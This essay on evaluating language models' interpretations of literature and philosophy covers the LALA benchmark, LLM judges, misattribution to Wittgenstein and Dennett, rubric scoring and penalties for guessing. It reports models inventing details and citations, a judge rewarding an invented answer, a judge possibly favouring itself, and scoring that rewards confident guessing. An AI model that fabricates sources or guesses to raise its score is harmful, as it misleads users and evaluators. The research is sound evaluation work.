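In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) by Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 17 models wrote free-form answers to 236 questions. Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions, each with an ideal answer. Human assessors gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and a model's score is the share of possible points it earned. On the 222 questions used for the main comparison, Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 64.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59.9%.

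Literary analysis was harder, and the 17 models averaged 35.1% on the 40 questions that tested it. Two were base models, which have not yet been trained to answer questions, and these scored below 3% overall. Leaving them out would raise the literary average to just under 40% at most. The three leading models did better. Assessors also marked the separate skills that each question tested, and these three got full credit for 52.5% of the skills in the wider group of questions about texts.

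GPT-5.6 Sol also served as a judge, marking relevance, accuracy and coverage of the ideal answer separately. Literary answers averaged 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage. Typical answers were on topic but left out much of what the question's author wanted. The low accuracy mark is more worrying, although it reflects misreadings as well as invented content.

When a literary question allowed several reasonable interpretations, assessors judged whether the answer addressed the points that the question's writer considered necessary. Suppose a question about the end of "A slumber did my spirit seal" requires the point that Lucy has joined the life of nature, as Bateson thought. An answer that uses only accurate quotations to defend Brooks's reading, in which the lines express horror at her lifeless body, could score 1 or even 0 for omitting that point, even if the assessor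 did not think Brooks was wrong. A shallower answer that mentioned both readings might well score higher.

For about 50 of the 236 questions, the ideal answer was only an example of a correct answer, so rival readings had a better chance of being marked correct. Assessors had to judge these responses against the question itself, which left more to their discretion. Because each answer received only one human mark, Foster and colleagues could not measure how often assessors would agree. They recommend that future questions state the range of acceptable answers.

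Sometimes the ideal answer is that the text is ambiguous. In one exchange, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the story" or "leave it out". DeepSeek R1 insisted on the second meaning and Gemini on the first, and both also described the listener's mood, which the exchange doesn't establish. Full credit required both meanings. Marking down a single reading is fair here, because the question was what the reply implied, and the words support two opposite answers.

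### Two misleading questions about *Othello*

Some of the questions have a false premise. One quotes the speech in which Othello says of Desdemona, "when I love thee not, / Chaos is come again", and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, he has no suspicions yet. He calls her an "excellent wretch", but Samuel Johnson, who edited Shakespeare in the eighteenth century, explained that "wretch" was then a term of the fondest tenderness.

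Another question is how the meaning of "honest" in the play "is resolved into unambiguous praise of the tragic hero". The tragic hero is Othello, but the characters keep calling Iago honest while he deceives them. A good answer has to reject the premise and explain the irony.

On each question, the 17 models together earned ten of the 34 possible points, an average of 29.41%. That total could come from five perfect answers and 12 failures, or from ten half-right answers and seven failures. A model could also reject the false premise and still lose a point for leaving out the old meaning of "wretch". The averages therefore don't show how many models accepted the premise.

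These premises are less clear-cut than a book credited to the wrong jurist. Earlier in the same scene, Iago watches Cassio leave Desdemona and mutters, "I like not that." A critic could accept that Othello isn't jealous yet and still hear dread in his mention of chaos. The ideal answer calls his endearment "total and unambiguous", so a strict assessor might mark that reading down.

An evaluator looking for hallucinations could avoid the problem by checking the order of events. If an answer explains the speech by saying that Othello has already seen his handkerchief in Cassio's hand, it is wrong under any reading, because he doesn't see it there until the next act.

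### The same ranking from different marks

Foster and colleagues report that the human assessors and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the models almost identically. They agreed on the better model in 132 of 136 pairs, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that Sol can tell strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't show that Sol can mark a particular answer correctly.

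Suppose a human and an LLM both mark ten answers from each of two chatbots as right or wrong. The human accepts answers 1 to 7 from the first chatbot and 1 to 4 from the second. The LLM accepts 4 to 10 from the first and 5 to 8 from the second. Both judges give the chatbots seven and four out of ten, so their scores and rankings are identical, yet they agree on only six of the 20 answers. The disagreement doesn't show up in the averages because a judge's undeserved passes cancel out its undeserved failures.

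In LALA, the humans marked answers to the original questions, while Sol marked answers the models gave to up to ten reworded versions of each of 222 questions. Because the humans and Sol marked different answers, nobody can calculate from these marks how often a human and Sol would agree on a single answer.

The closest available comparison is between a model's human mark on a question and its average mark from Sol on the reworded versions. These marks, out of two, differed by at least one point in 20.7% of cases. On one literary question, the human marks averaged 88% and Sol's averaged 2%. The second LLM judge, Alibaba's small Qwen3 14B, gave answers to the reworded versions of that question 5%, so those answers may have been worse than the original ones. Some rewordings changed the task. One turned a request for a "Miltonic sonnet", which has a definite form, into one for a sonnet "inspired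 by Milton".

Knowing which model wrote an answer may also have affected the marks. The human assessors could see the models' names, which also appeared in the record labels given to Sol. Sol ranked itself second, while the humans ranked it third.

### An invented joke gets full marks

Sol and Qwen marked the same answers, so their disagreements are easier to interpret. They gave identical marks to 66.5% of 36,227 answers. One judge gave no points and the other gave full marks in only 0.6% of cases.

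One of those cases was about a joke. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got this number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop that morning. They laugh because "a number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing, and Rob has answered as if she had asked about his shirt.

GPT-OSS 120B explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane "the track number of a song about a gardener". There is no record or song in the story. Sol scored this answer 0, but Qwen gave it full marks because the answer explained a double meaning involving a phone number. Qwen had the ideal answer to compare it with, but seems to have rewarded the right kind of explanation without checking whether the details were in the text.

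Errors like this can change a model's ranking. GPT-OSS 120B came second in Qwen's ranking and eleventh in both of the others. Qwen also gave higher marks on a question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. The humans gave 0 to all 17 original answers, and Sol gave 0 to 168 of the 170 answers to reworded versions. Qwen's marks for those 170 answers averaged 28.5%.

*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in marking interpretations of interviews. In one case, an LLM judge gave full marks to a response that met the formal requirements. Human evaluators marked it lower because it treated a remark that only acknowledged a change of topic as one of the speaker's main points.

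### Asking the poet

For *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (2026), Wang, Wong and colleagues asked six Chinese poets to mark GPT-4's interpretations of their own poems. Each poet supplied eight recent poems, so the model was unlikely to be able to repeat existing criticism. A mark of 100 meant an interpretation fully matched what the poet had in mind.

For most of the poems, the average marks for imagery, rhythm, emotion and the other aspects fell between 76 and 81. The lowest average mark was 73.75 out of 100, but the abstract presents this as a share of interpretations, saying that they matched the poets' intentions "in over 73% of the cases". The poets' marks also don't distinguish between interpretations that overlook an image and those that invent one.

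GPT-4 also had to pick the most poetic sentence in each of 48 poems. It chose the poet's own favourite in 20. In 25 others, the poet thought its choice was poetic but not the best. Treating those 25 choices as errors is like marking the public's anger at Justine as wrong evidence, since the sentences were in the poems and the poets found them poetic.

Hirsch would have valued the poets' verdicts as evidence, but Wimsatt and Beardsley would have disregarded them. Fiction writers have been less satisfied than the poets. In Columbia Engineering's *Can AI Understand Literature?*, a researcher describes an earlier study with authors and says that even the best model was "only about 50/50" at reliably analysing any given story.

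The same team tested LLM judges on 40 of the Chinese poems in *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026). This time the humans and the models marked the same interpretations. The poets' average was 79.1.

| LLM judge | Average with ordinary instructions | Average when playing the poet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.5 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Turbo | 87.7 | 92.7 |

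All four judges were too generous. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written the interpretations, gave the highest marks under ordinary instructions. Telling the judges to play the poem's author moved two of their averages closer to the poets' and two further away. These are older models, and Sol was stricter in LALA than the human assessors, so an evaluator can't assume that every LLM judge is too generous.

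### Marking without a stored reading

Teachers often mark essays on poems without a reference answer. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) did the same in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, an experiment with 400 readers. Each reader picked out features of three poems, such as an unusual word, and explained what each one contributed. Two graders with English degrees marked whether the feature was correct, how insightful the explanation was and how well it was written. They used the same criteria to mark the GPT-4o interpretations that some readers saw.

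The two graders first trained together on practice answers until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. To test their consistency, both then independently marked the work of 70 readers. They agreed on 85.4% of the decisions about features, and their quality marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.76, where 1 means identical marks. Critics from different schools might agree less, but the result shows that people can mark readings fairly consistently without deciding in advance which reading is right.

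It is less certain that LLM judges could do this fairly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how human examiners and LLMs marked Thai bar exam essays. Where the official marking rules left a question of interpretation open, the examiners split into several coherent positions, but the LLM judges followed only the majority position. Close agreement among LLM judges could therefore hide a bias against minority readings. The study was about law, and nobody has shown that the same happens with poems.

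*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes that literary scholars make three separate judgments about a model's reading. They would first look for errors such as invented evidence, then judge how well the accurate evidence supports the reading, and finally say how plausible they find the reading. Two scholars could then disagree about a reading but agree that the model had argued for it well.

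Hershcovich and colleagues use an example from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore". The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares the city to the "new Jerusalem" of the Book of Revelation. One reader might connect the comparison with her approaching death, and another might enjoy the comedy of a practical woman inspecting heaven. The story can support both readings, so the researchers would grade each one separately instead of making scholars divide their support between them.

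Under this scheme, Gemini's answer about Justine's trial would pass the first judgment, since the passage is in *Frankenstein*, and could do well on the second. The scheme is still a proposal, and Hershcovich and colleagues say researchers need to test whether scholars who prefer different readings give similar marks for how well each reading is supported.

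## When is an account of a philosopher a misattribution?

Philosophers often write "Kant argues" when they mean the best argument they can make from Kant's text. A historian who reads the sentence as a report of what Kant thought may find it false. An evaluator marking a chatbot's account of a philosopher therefore has to decide whether the chatbot is offering the best argument it can make from the text or reporting what the philosopher thought.

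In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), the American philosopher Richard Rorty distinguished two ways of reconstructing a past philosopher's views. A *historical reconstruction* explains what the philosopher meant in his own terms. It follows Skinner's principle, so the philosopher must have been able to accept it. A *rational reconstruction* restates his views in our terms, so that we can argue with him as a colleague. A rational reconstruction of Aristotle, for example, must be one that "an ideally reasonable and educated Aristotle" could accept, even if the Aristotle who lived in Athens would have rejected it.

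Transcendental idealism is Kant's doctrine that the things we experience in space and time are appearances, not things as they are in themselves. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson tried to keep what he found valuable in Kant's account of experience and discard this doctrine. The sentence "Kant's account of experience does not depend on transcendental idealism" is a serious claim if it is meant as a rational reconstruction, and Strawson's readers still debate it. It is false as a historical reconstruction, because Kant thought his account needed the doctrine.

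Rorty had no objection to anachronism if writers know what they are doing. We say, for example, that Columbus discovered America, although he thought he had reached Asia. This suggests testing whether a chatbot credits a reconstruction to the interpreter who made it. "Strawson argued that Kant's account works without transcendental idealism" is a correct report about Strawson. If the chatbot tells a student that Kant thought this, it has misattributed Strawson's rational reconstruction to Kant.

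Rorty also thought that historians could, ideally, all agree on a historical reconstruction. A newly found manuscript, for example, might settle a dispute about what Locke would have said to Thomas Hobbes. He didn't expect the same agreement on rational reconstructions, because followers of Frege and followers of Heidegger would each "re-educate Plato in a different way". A benchmark could therefore store a reference answer for what Plato meant more safely than for the best version of his argument. But people often disagree about historical reconstructions too, as the PhilPapers respondents did about Hume.

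The two kinds of reconstruction are also harder to separate than Rorty first suggested. Beaney (2013), in *Analytic Philosophy and History of Philosophy*, points out that Rorty told philosophers to do them separately, then wrote in a footnote that they can never be independent. Rorty's reason was that we can't work out what the dead meant without some idea of how much they got right. For example, a translator who finds that Aristotle has said something absurd will suspect the translation before blaming Aristotle. So even a careful historical account partly reflects the historian's own judgment about what is reasonable.

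Rorty went further and said we could describe Locke as learning what he "really meant" in one of his books only after talking in heaven with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls. An evaluator can't use "really meant" in that sense, because it would excuse almost any attribution. For example, it would excuse a chatbot that attributed a twentieth-century theory of justice to Locke, on the grounds that he would eventually have accepted it.

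Rorty wanted to abolish *doxography*, a way of writing about philosophers that assumes all the great ones answered the same questions. A user who asks a chatbot what ten great philosophers thought about consciousness is inviting doxography. Some of the ten may never have asked the question in that form, so an evaluator should accept "he did not discuss this" as an answer and be suspicious of a list that gives a view for all ten.

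### Kripke's Wittgenstein

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) is the best-known example of a philosopher credited with views that may be his interpreter's. In section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be made to fit the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, built a famous argument from this paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

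Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have said 5. Perhaps you meant a different function, which Kripke called *quus*:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and that your memory is perfect. He asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus and not quus.

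You might say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke's sceptic has three replies. Your dispositions are finite, but addition covers numbers too large for you to think about. You are also disposed to make some mistakes, which are not part of what you mean. Finally, a disposition only describes what you will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what you *ought* to say. You might instead say that you had a definition in mind, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words just as he reinterpreted "plus".

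The sceptic also rejects every other candidate and concludes that there is no such fact. If so, it seems that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke's Wittgenstein finds this intolerable and avoids it by giving up the assumption that meaning something requires a fact of this kind. Members of a community may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Kripke called this a "sceptical solution" because it concedes to the sceptic that there is no such fact.

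Many scholars deny that Wittgenstein conceded this. Later in section 201 he writes that the paradox rests on "a misunderstanding" and that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an interpretation". Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker, Colin McGinn and John McDowell argue that Kripke overlooked the importance of these remarks. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, each interpretation would need another, and nothing would settle what the rule requires. On their reading, Wittgenstein describes the paradox to show that this view of understanding is wrong, so he has no sceptical problem to solve.

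These critics disagree about what Wittgenstein thought instead. Baker, Hacker and McGinn think he would have accepted that someone isolated from birth could follow rules, while McDowell thinks that, for Wittgenstein, rules depend on the customs of a community. An evaluator could therefore be fairly confident that Wittgenstein was not the sceptic Kripke describes, but still have no agreed reference answer for what Wittgenstein did think.

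Kripke presented "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him". He did not endorse the argument, and he expected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of many of his formulations. But he also called the paradox the central problem of the *Investigations*, and that claim about Wittgenstein's book is open to criticism despite his disclaimer. In *Man as the Measure*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher David Pears doubted that the problem must have struck Wittgenstein in the form it takes when developed in depth.

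### Marking three answers

Suppose a student asks what Wittgenstein thought about following rules, and three chatbots reply. These answers are illustrations that no chatbot produced.

- "Wittgenstein argued that no fact about a speaker settles what she means by a word."
- "On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein argued that no fact about a speaker settles what she means by a word."
- "Wittgenstein thought that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, as he explains in section 742 of the *Philosophical Investigations*."

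The answer that names Kripke is correct. An evaluator can check it in Kripke's book, and McDowell could accept it as accurate even though he thinks Kripke was wrong. But it is incomplete, because the student asked about Wittgenstein and doesn't learn that many specialists reject Kripke's reading.

Without the words "on Kripke's reading", the same claim attributes the view directly to Wittgenstein, which Kripke did not fully vouch for. An evaluator who thinks the end of section 201 is decisive against Kripke's reading can mark the claim as a misattributed teaching. Some philosophers still defend parts of that reading, however, so a more cautious mark would be "contested reading presented as settled". Under either mark, the claim is not an invention, because Kripke drew it from Wittgenstein's text.

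The answer that cites section 742 contains a fabricated citation, because the numbered sections in the main part of the *Investigations* end at 693, and recent editions start again from 1 in the second part. Yet this answer describes Wittgenstein's view better than the one that begins "Wittgenstein argued", because it closely follows what he wrote in section 201. If the chatbot had cited section 520 instead, the citation would not support the claim, because that section exists but is about propositions and pictures.

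A claim that begins "on Kripke's reading" can still be a misattribution. "On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that nobody means anything by any word" is false, because the sceptical solution is meant to avoid that conclusion. "Kripke believed that no fact settles what we mean" is wrong too. To avoid the problem, philosophers attribute these views to "Kripkenstein", whom PhilPapers' *kripkenstein on meaning* describes as a fictional character. A chatbot can report what Kripkenstein holds without implying that Kripke or Wittgenstein agreed.

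A genuine quotation may not settle what Wittgenstein thought. He left a huge quantity of notes in which he tried out ideas and came back to them. *The Paradox in PU § 201* warns against searching them for useful sentences, because an isolated remark shows what he once wrote and not what he concluded. Even when a chatbot quotes a notebook accurately, the evaluator still has to ask whether Wittgenstein kept the thought.

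### Could experts recognise the real Dennett?

A chatbot can also misattribute a view without drawing on an interpreter's mistake, by writing what a philosopher might plausibly have said. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested how convincing such imitations can be. They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model, without choosing the best ones.

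Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to get 80% right, but the 25 who took part got 51%. On one question about robots and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people, recruited from the general public, had to find the answer by "an actual human philosopher" and did little better than chance.

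In nearly half of their choices, experts credited Dennett with words that a language model had produced. The test made them choose one answer every time, so they might not have accepted those words as his in ordinary reading. It also measured whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether it reported his views correctly. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that the model's answers did not reliably represent what Dennett thought.

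Readers who judge an attribution by whether it sounds right can miss a misattribution, because a model that has learned a philosopher's vocabulary, favourite examples and habits of argument can produce a view that fits the rest of his work but that he never expressed. The passage that ChatGPT made up for Trepczyński and credited to Aquinas may have come about this way. "Dennett would probably say this" can be a reasonable guess, like a historian's guess about what Locke would have said to Hobbes, but "Dennett says this" is a claim that he wrote or said it, and someone has to find where he did.

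This early experiment tested an old model on one philosopher. Newer models write better imitations, but they also draw on more knowledge and can often search for the text, so the 51% figure is weak evidence of how often they mislead experts now.

Later evidence is limited. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, warns that models produce philosophical arguments without grounding them in sources and often omit citations. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) reviews 151 papers on the use of language models in research, and its discussion of philosophy still begins with the Dennett experiment. That experiment can't provide a rate of misattribution, because its experts identified an author and did not judge whether each answer was faithful to Dennett's work.

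### Reading the opinion, not the reputation

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find philosophical views in a text, although the texts are by judges rather than philosophers. It uses 220 opinions from 110 US Supreme Court cases, with one opinion for the Court and one dissent from each case. Three people with legal training answered 14 questions about the reasoning in every opinion, such as whether it followed the text of a law or the purpose behind it. They could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say".

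Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then answered the same questions. They were told to judge only the reasoning in the opinion, without inferring anything from the judge's reputation, politics or positions in other cases, or treating the outcome of the case as evidence by itself.

In the 2020 case *Bostock v. Clayton County*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, wrote that federal law forbids employers to dismiss people for being gay or transgender. He argued from the words of the law, which bans discrimination because of sex. Someone might wrongly infer the opposite ruling from his reputation, or progressive reasoning from the outcome. Historians made the same kind of mistake about the young Locke.

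The three annotators agreed in 69% of pairwise comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.474. They agreed most on questions such as whether an opinion favoured text or purpose, and least on whether it favoured treating everyone alike or correcting disadvantages (50.8%). Models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The models also chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often where the annotators were divided, as a cautious reader should.

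This agreement doesn't prove that the models followed the rule about reputation. Zheng and colleagues include the rule in the models' instructions but do not list it in the human annotators' instructions. Supreme Court justices are famous, so the humans and the models could sometimes have agreed because both relied on prior knowledge of a judge.

In another part of the study, models had to predict a judge's answer to the main legal question in a case from the facts alone, and the prompt told them not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome. Their answers still matched the Court's decision 90.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have matched 57.3%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recalling the decisions. An instruction may likewise fail to stop models from using a remembered reputation.

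Zheng and colleagues also tested how well a judge's general leanings predict a particular decision. They gave the models a profile of the judge, built from earlier opinions, but withheld the judge's name. Without a profile, the test's design guaranteed an average accuracy of 50%. With one, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. The models were still wrong more than a third of the time on average, partly because they kept favouring the Court's decision when the judge had dissented.

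An evaluator could test for reliance on reputation more directly by giving a model the same opinion under different judges' names. If the model's account of the reasoning changes with the name, it isn't relying only on the text. The same test would work with a little-known passage of philosophy, labelled once as Hume's and once as Kant's.

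## How should a whole interpretive answer be scored?

After checking every claim in a chatbot's answer, an evaluator still has to combine the verdicts into an overall result. A single percentage is easy to publish, but it can count an invented stanza and a defensible reading as the same kind of failure.

The scheme below keeps them apart. It combines methods from studies of law and religion in which evaluators assessed sources separately from conclusions, labelled some claims "unsettled" or marked each error in an answer. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

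| Verdict | Meaning | Can it count as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The cited work, passage or wording doesn't exist | Yes |
| Misattributed | The named author, school or group did not hold this view | Yes |
| Unsupported | The source contradicts the claim or doesn't bear it out | Yes |
| Contested but held | Some competent readers defend the reading and others reject it | No |
| Well supported | The sources bear the claim out | No |
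| Not determinable | The available evidence can't settle the claim | Usually not, but the evaluator reports the number |

Fabricated, misattributed and unsupported claims count only if the chatbot states them with confidence. If the evaluator can't find a cited source but can't show that it doesn't exist, the claim is not determinable.

### Ten claims about one poem

Suppose a user asks what the end of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal" means. The benchmark's reference answer is a short version of Brooks's reading, in which the girl neither hears nor sees, the earth carries her round with rocks and stones and trees, and the ending is horrifying because she has become dead matter. The judge accepts a claim only if the reference answer contains it.

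The chatbot's answer, an illustration that no chatbot produced, makes ten claims:

| Claim | Kind | Against the reference | Separate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleridge copied the poem into a letter in 1799 | Existence | Wrong | Well supported |
| In a third stanza, the girl speaks from the trees | Existence | Wrong | Fabricated |
| The poem says she "neither hears nor sees" | Wording | Right | Well supported |
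| It ends with "rocks and stones and trees" | Wording | Right | Well supported |
| Bateson found the ending consoling | Attribution | Wrong | Well supported |
| Brooks agreed with Bateson | Attribution | Wrong | Misattributed |
| All critics now read the poem this way | Attribution | Wrong | Misattributed |
| The opening shows that the speaker had long feared her death | Support | Wrong | Unsupported |
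| The ending is consoling | Correctness | Wrong | Contested but held |
| Wordsworth was imagining his sister's death | Correctness | Wrong | Not determinable |

The poem has only two stanzas, and its speaker says he had "no human fears". Coleridge guessed in his letter that Wordsworth had been imagining his sister's death, but nobody can confirm it. If the chatbot had written "Coleridge thought that Wordsworth was probably imagining his sister's death", the letter would have been good evidence for the claim.

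Eight of the ten claims fail against the reference, so the single score gives a hallucination rate of 80%. Under the separate verdicts, one claim is fabricated, two are misattributed and one is unsupported, so the rate is 4/10, or 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the claim about Wordsworth's sister, the rate is 4/9, or 44%. A stricter evaluator might count that claim because the chatbot stated as fact something nobody can know, which gives 5/10, or 50%. Each choice is defensible if the evaluator explains it.

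The evaluator can also calculate a rate for each kind of claim:

| Kind | Hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Wording | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Attribution | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Support | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Correctness | One contested, one not determinable | None |

Ten claims are far too few to give reliable rates. But if the same pattern held over several hundred answers, a developer would learn that the chatbot quotes poems accurately but misreports what critics say about them.

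The 80% score doesn't show this, and four of the eight failures it includes are not clear hallucinations. Two are true statements that the reference omits, one is a reading that critics defend, and one is a guess that nobody can check. Another chatbot could make no mistakes and still score 80% by adding eight accurate claims about Bateson, Coleridge and "Tintern Abbey" to the two quotations.

A chatbot can lower even separate rates by padding its answer with accurate claims. If it added ten accurate quotations from the poem, its overall rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but the answer would still contain the same four hallucinations. Evaluators should therefore publish counts as well as rates. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Google's agent gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy, and Perplexity's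 gave 31 with 90%. The rates are only nine points apart, but these figures imply about 21 bad citations from Google's agent and three from Perplexity's.

### Criteria instead of a reference answer

Checking claims shows what is wrong with an answer but not what it has left out. For that, evaluators can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Sharma and colleagues wrote 2,593 of them for 101 research requests. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those weighted 4 or 5 in either direction are mandatory. Negative weights are for faults. The score is

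*S* = Σ *wm* / Σ *w*⁺

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *m* is 1 if the answer fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The bottom line adds up only the positive weights.

A rubric for Wordsworth's poem might give 5 points for supporting a reading with words from the text, 3 for reporting a rival reading and naming who holds it, and −5 for citing a passage that doesn't exist. An answer that did the first two would score 8/8, whether it supported Brooks's reading or Bateson's. If it also invented a stanza, it would score 3/8.

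The score depends heavily on the weights. If the rubric deducted only one point for the invention, the same answer would score 7/8, so a rubric score can't replace a count of hallucinations.

Three people worked on each rubric. One drafted the request and its criteria, another reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or technology who are skilled at designing tasks, not specialists in each subject. That may be enough for a question about consumer products, but at least one of the three should know Augustine's works if the question is about him.

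LLM judges then applied the criteria, and nine human annotators checked their judgments. When the only options were "met" and "not met", the judges' average F-score against the humans ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. When the judges could also choose "partly met", it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is expected, since three options leave more room for disagreement, but it is still a reason to split a criterion such as "discusses both critics accurately" into two, one for each critic, that an answer either meets or doesn't.

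Adding short examples to the criteria improved agreement slightly. Having a language model expand the criteria reduced it sharply, from 0.76 to 0.56 for the best judge.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch Bench II*, write much more specific criteria. They turned each of 132 published expert articles into a research task and had a language model extract criteria from the article. If the article met fewer than 90% of its own criteria on facts or analysis, the model had to start again. Annotators then cleaned up the criteria, and specialists spent more than 400 hours revising them. The final set has 9,430 criteria.

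One of their example criteria requires a report to say that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match. They prefer this to a criterion that only requires "reasons", because a judge who knows nothing about the subject might accept any plausible reason, including an invented one. But a report that argues well for a different explanation fails, as a rival reading of a poem can in LALA.

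The scores on this test are hard to interpret as error rates because a report can miss a criterion by getting a fact wrong, leaving it out or reaching another defensible conclusion. The best agent met 45.4% of the criteria in late 2025, and the highest score on the leaderboard in Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* is 56.1%.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by writing specific criteria for claims about sources and general ones for the reading itself. "Says that Brooks found the ending horrifying" is safe as a specific criterion, because Bateson's supporters also accept that he did. "Supports its reading with words from the poem" is a general criterion that leaves the choice of reading open, and a judge can check it against the poem. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday tasks, uses a similar rule for recommendations. Its criteria cover how thoroughly an answer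 compares the options and whether it respects the user's constraints, and personal preferences affect only optional points.

### Does the rubric take a side?

*MoReBench* (2025) applies rubrics to 1,000 moral dilemmas on which competent people often reach opposite conclusions. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, almost two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote the 23,018 criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. When two experts independently judged whether answers met the criteria, their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, close to the agreement between markers in the legal and Islamic studies.

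The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favoured one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for one course of action and another group wrote one for the alternative. The two sets of arguments scored an average of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.56). With only 30 dilemmas, the test could have missed a modest bias, and rubrics that favoured opposite conclusions could have cancelled out in the averages.

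A good way to test a theology rubric for bias would be to have a Catholic and a Baptist each write the best answer they can about infant baptism, then score both answers with it. If the Catholic's answers scored 0.8 and the Baptist's 0.5 across many such questions, the rubric would probably be favouring Catholic conclusions, even if unintentionally.

Rubrics also tend to reward length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score, which is the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average response length in characters. This discourages padding, but it would be a poor rule for contested questions. An answer that needs 2,000 characters to explain two readings fairly would have its score halved, while a 1,000-character answer that presented only one reading would keep its full score.

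### When scoring rewards guessing

Scoring answers by overall accuracy rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

In a later paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose taking points off for errors and telling the model the penalty in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points, so answering is worthwhile only if

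*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if its confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with 9 it is 90%. If a model has 60% confidence that Bateson wrote a certain sentence, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points under a penalty of 1, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 under a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Without stated penalties, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the scoring rules, the method improved every model's score.

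The penalty suits questions such as "Which critic found the ending consoling?" but not "Is the ending consoling?", which has no agreed answer for defining *p*. Abstaining when two answers disagree would also be a mistake on the second question, since both might be defensible. An evaluator could apply the penalty to an answer's claims about sources and score its interpretation with a rubric.

If a chatbot declines to choose between Brooks and Bateson but explains what each critic thought and why, it has made several claims that an evaluator can check, and it should get credit for those that are right. A bare "I don't know" is an abstention and should score 0, with no penalty.

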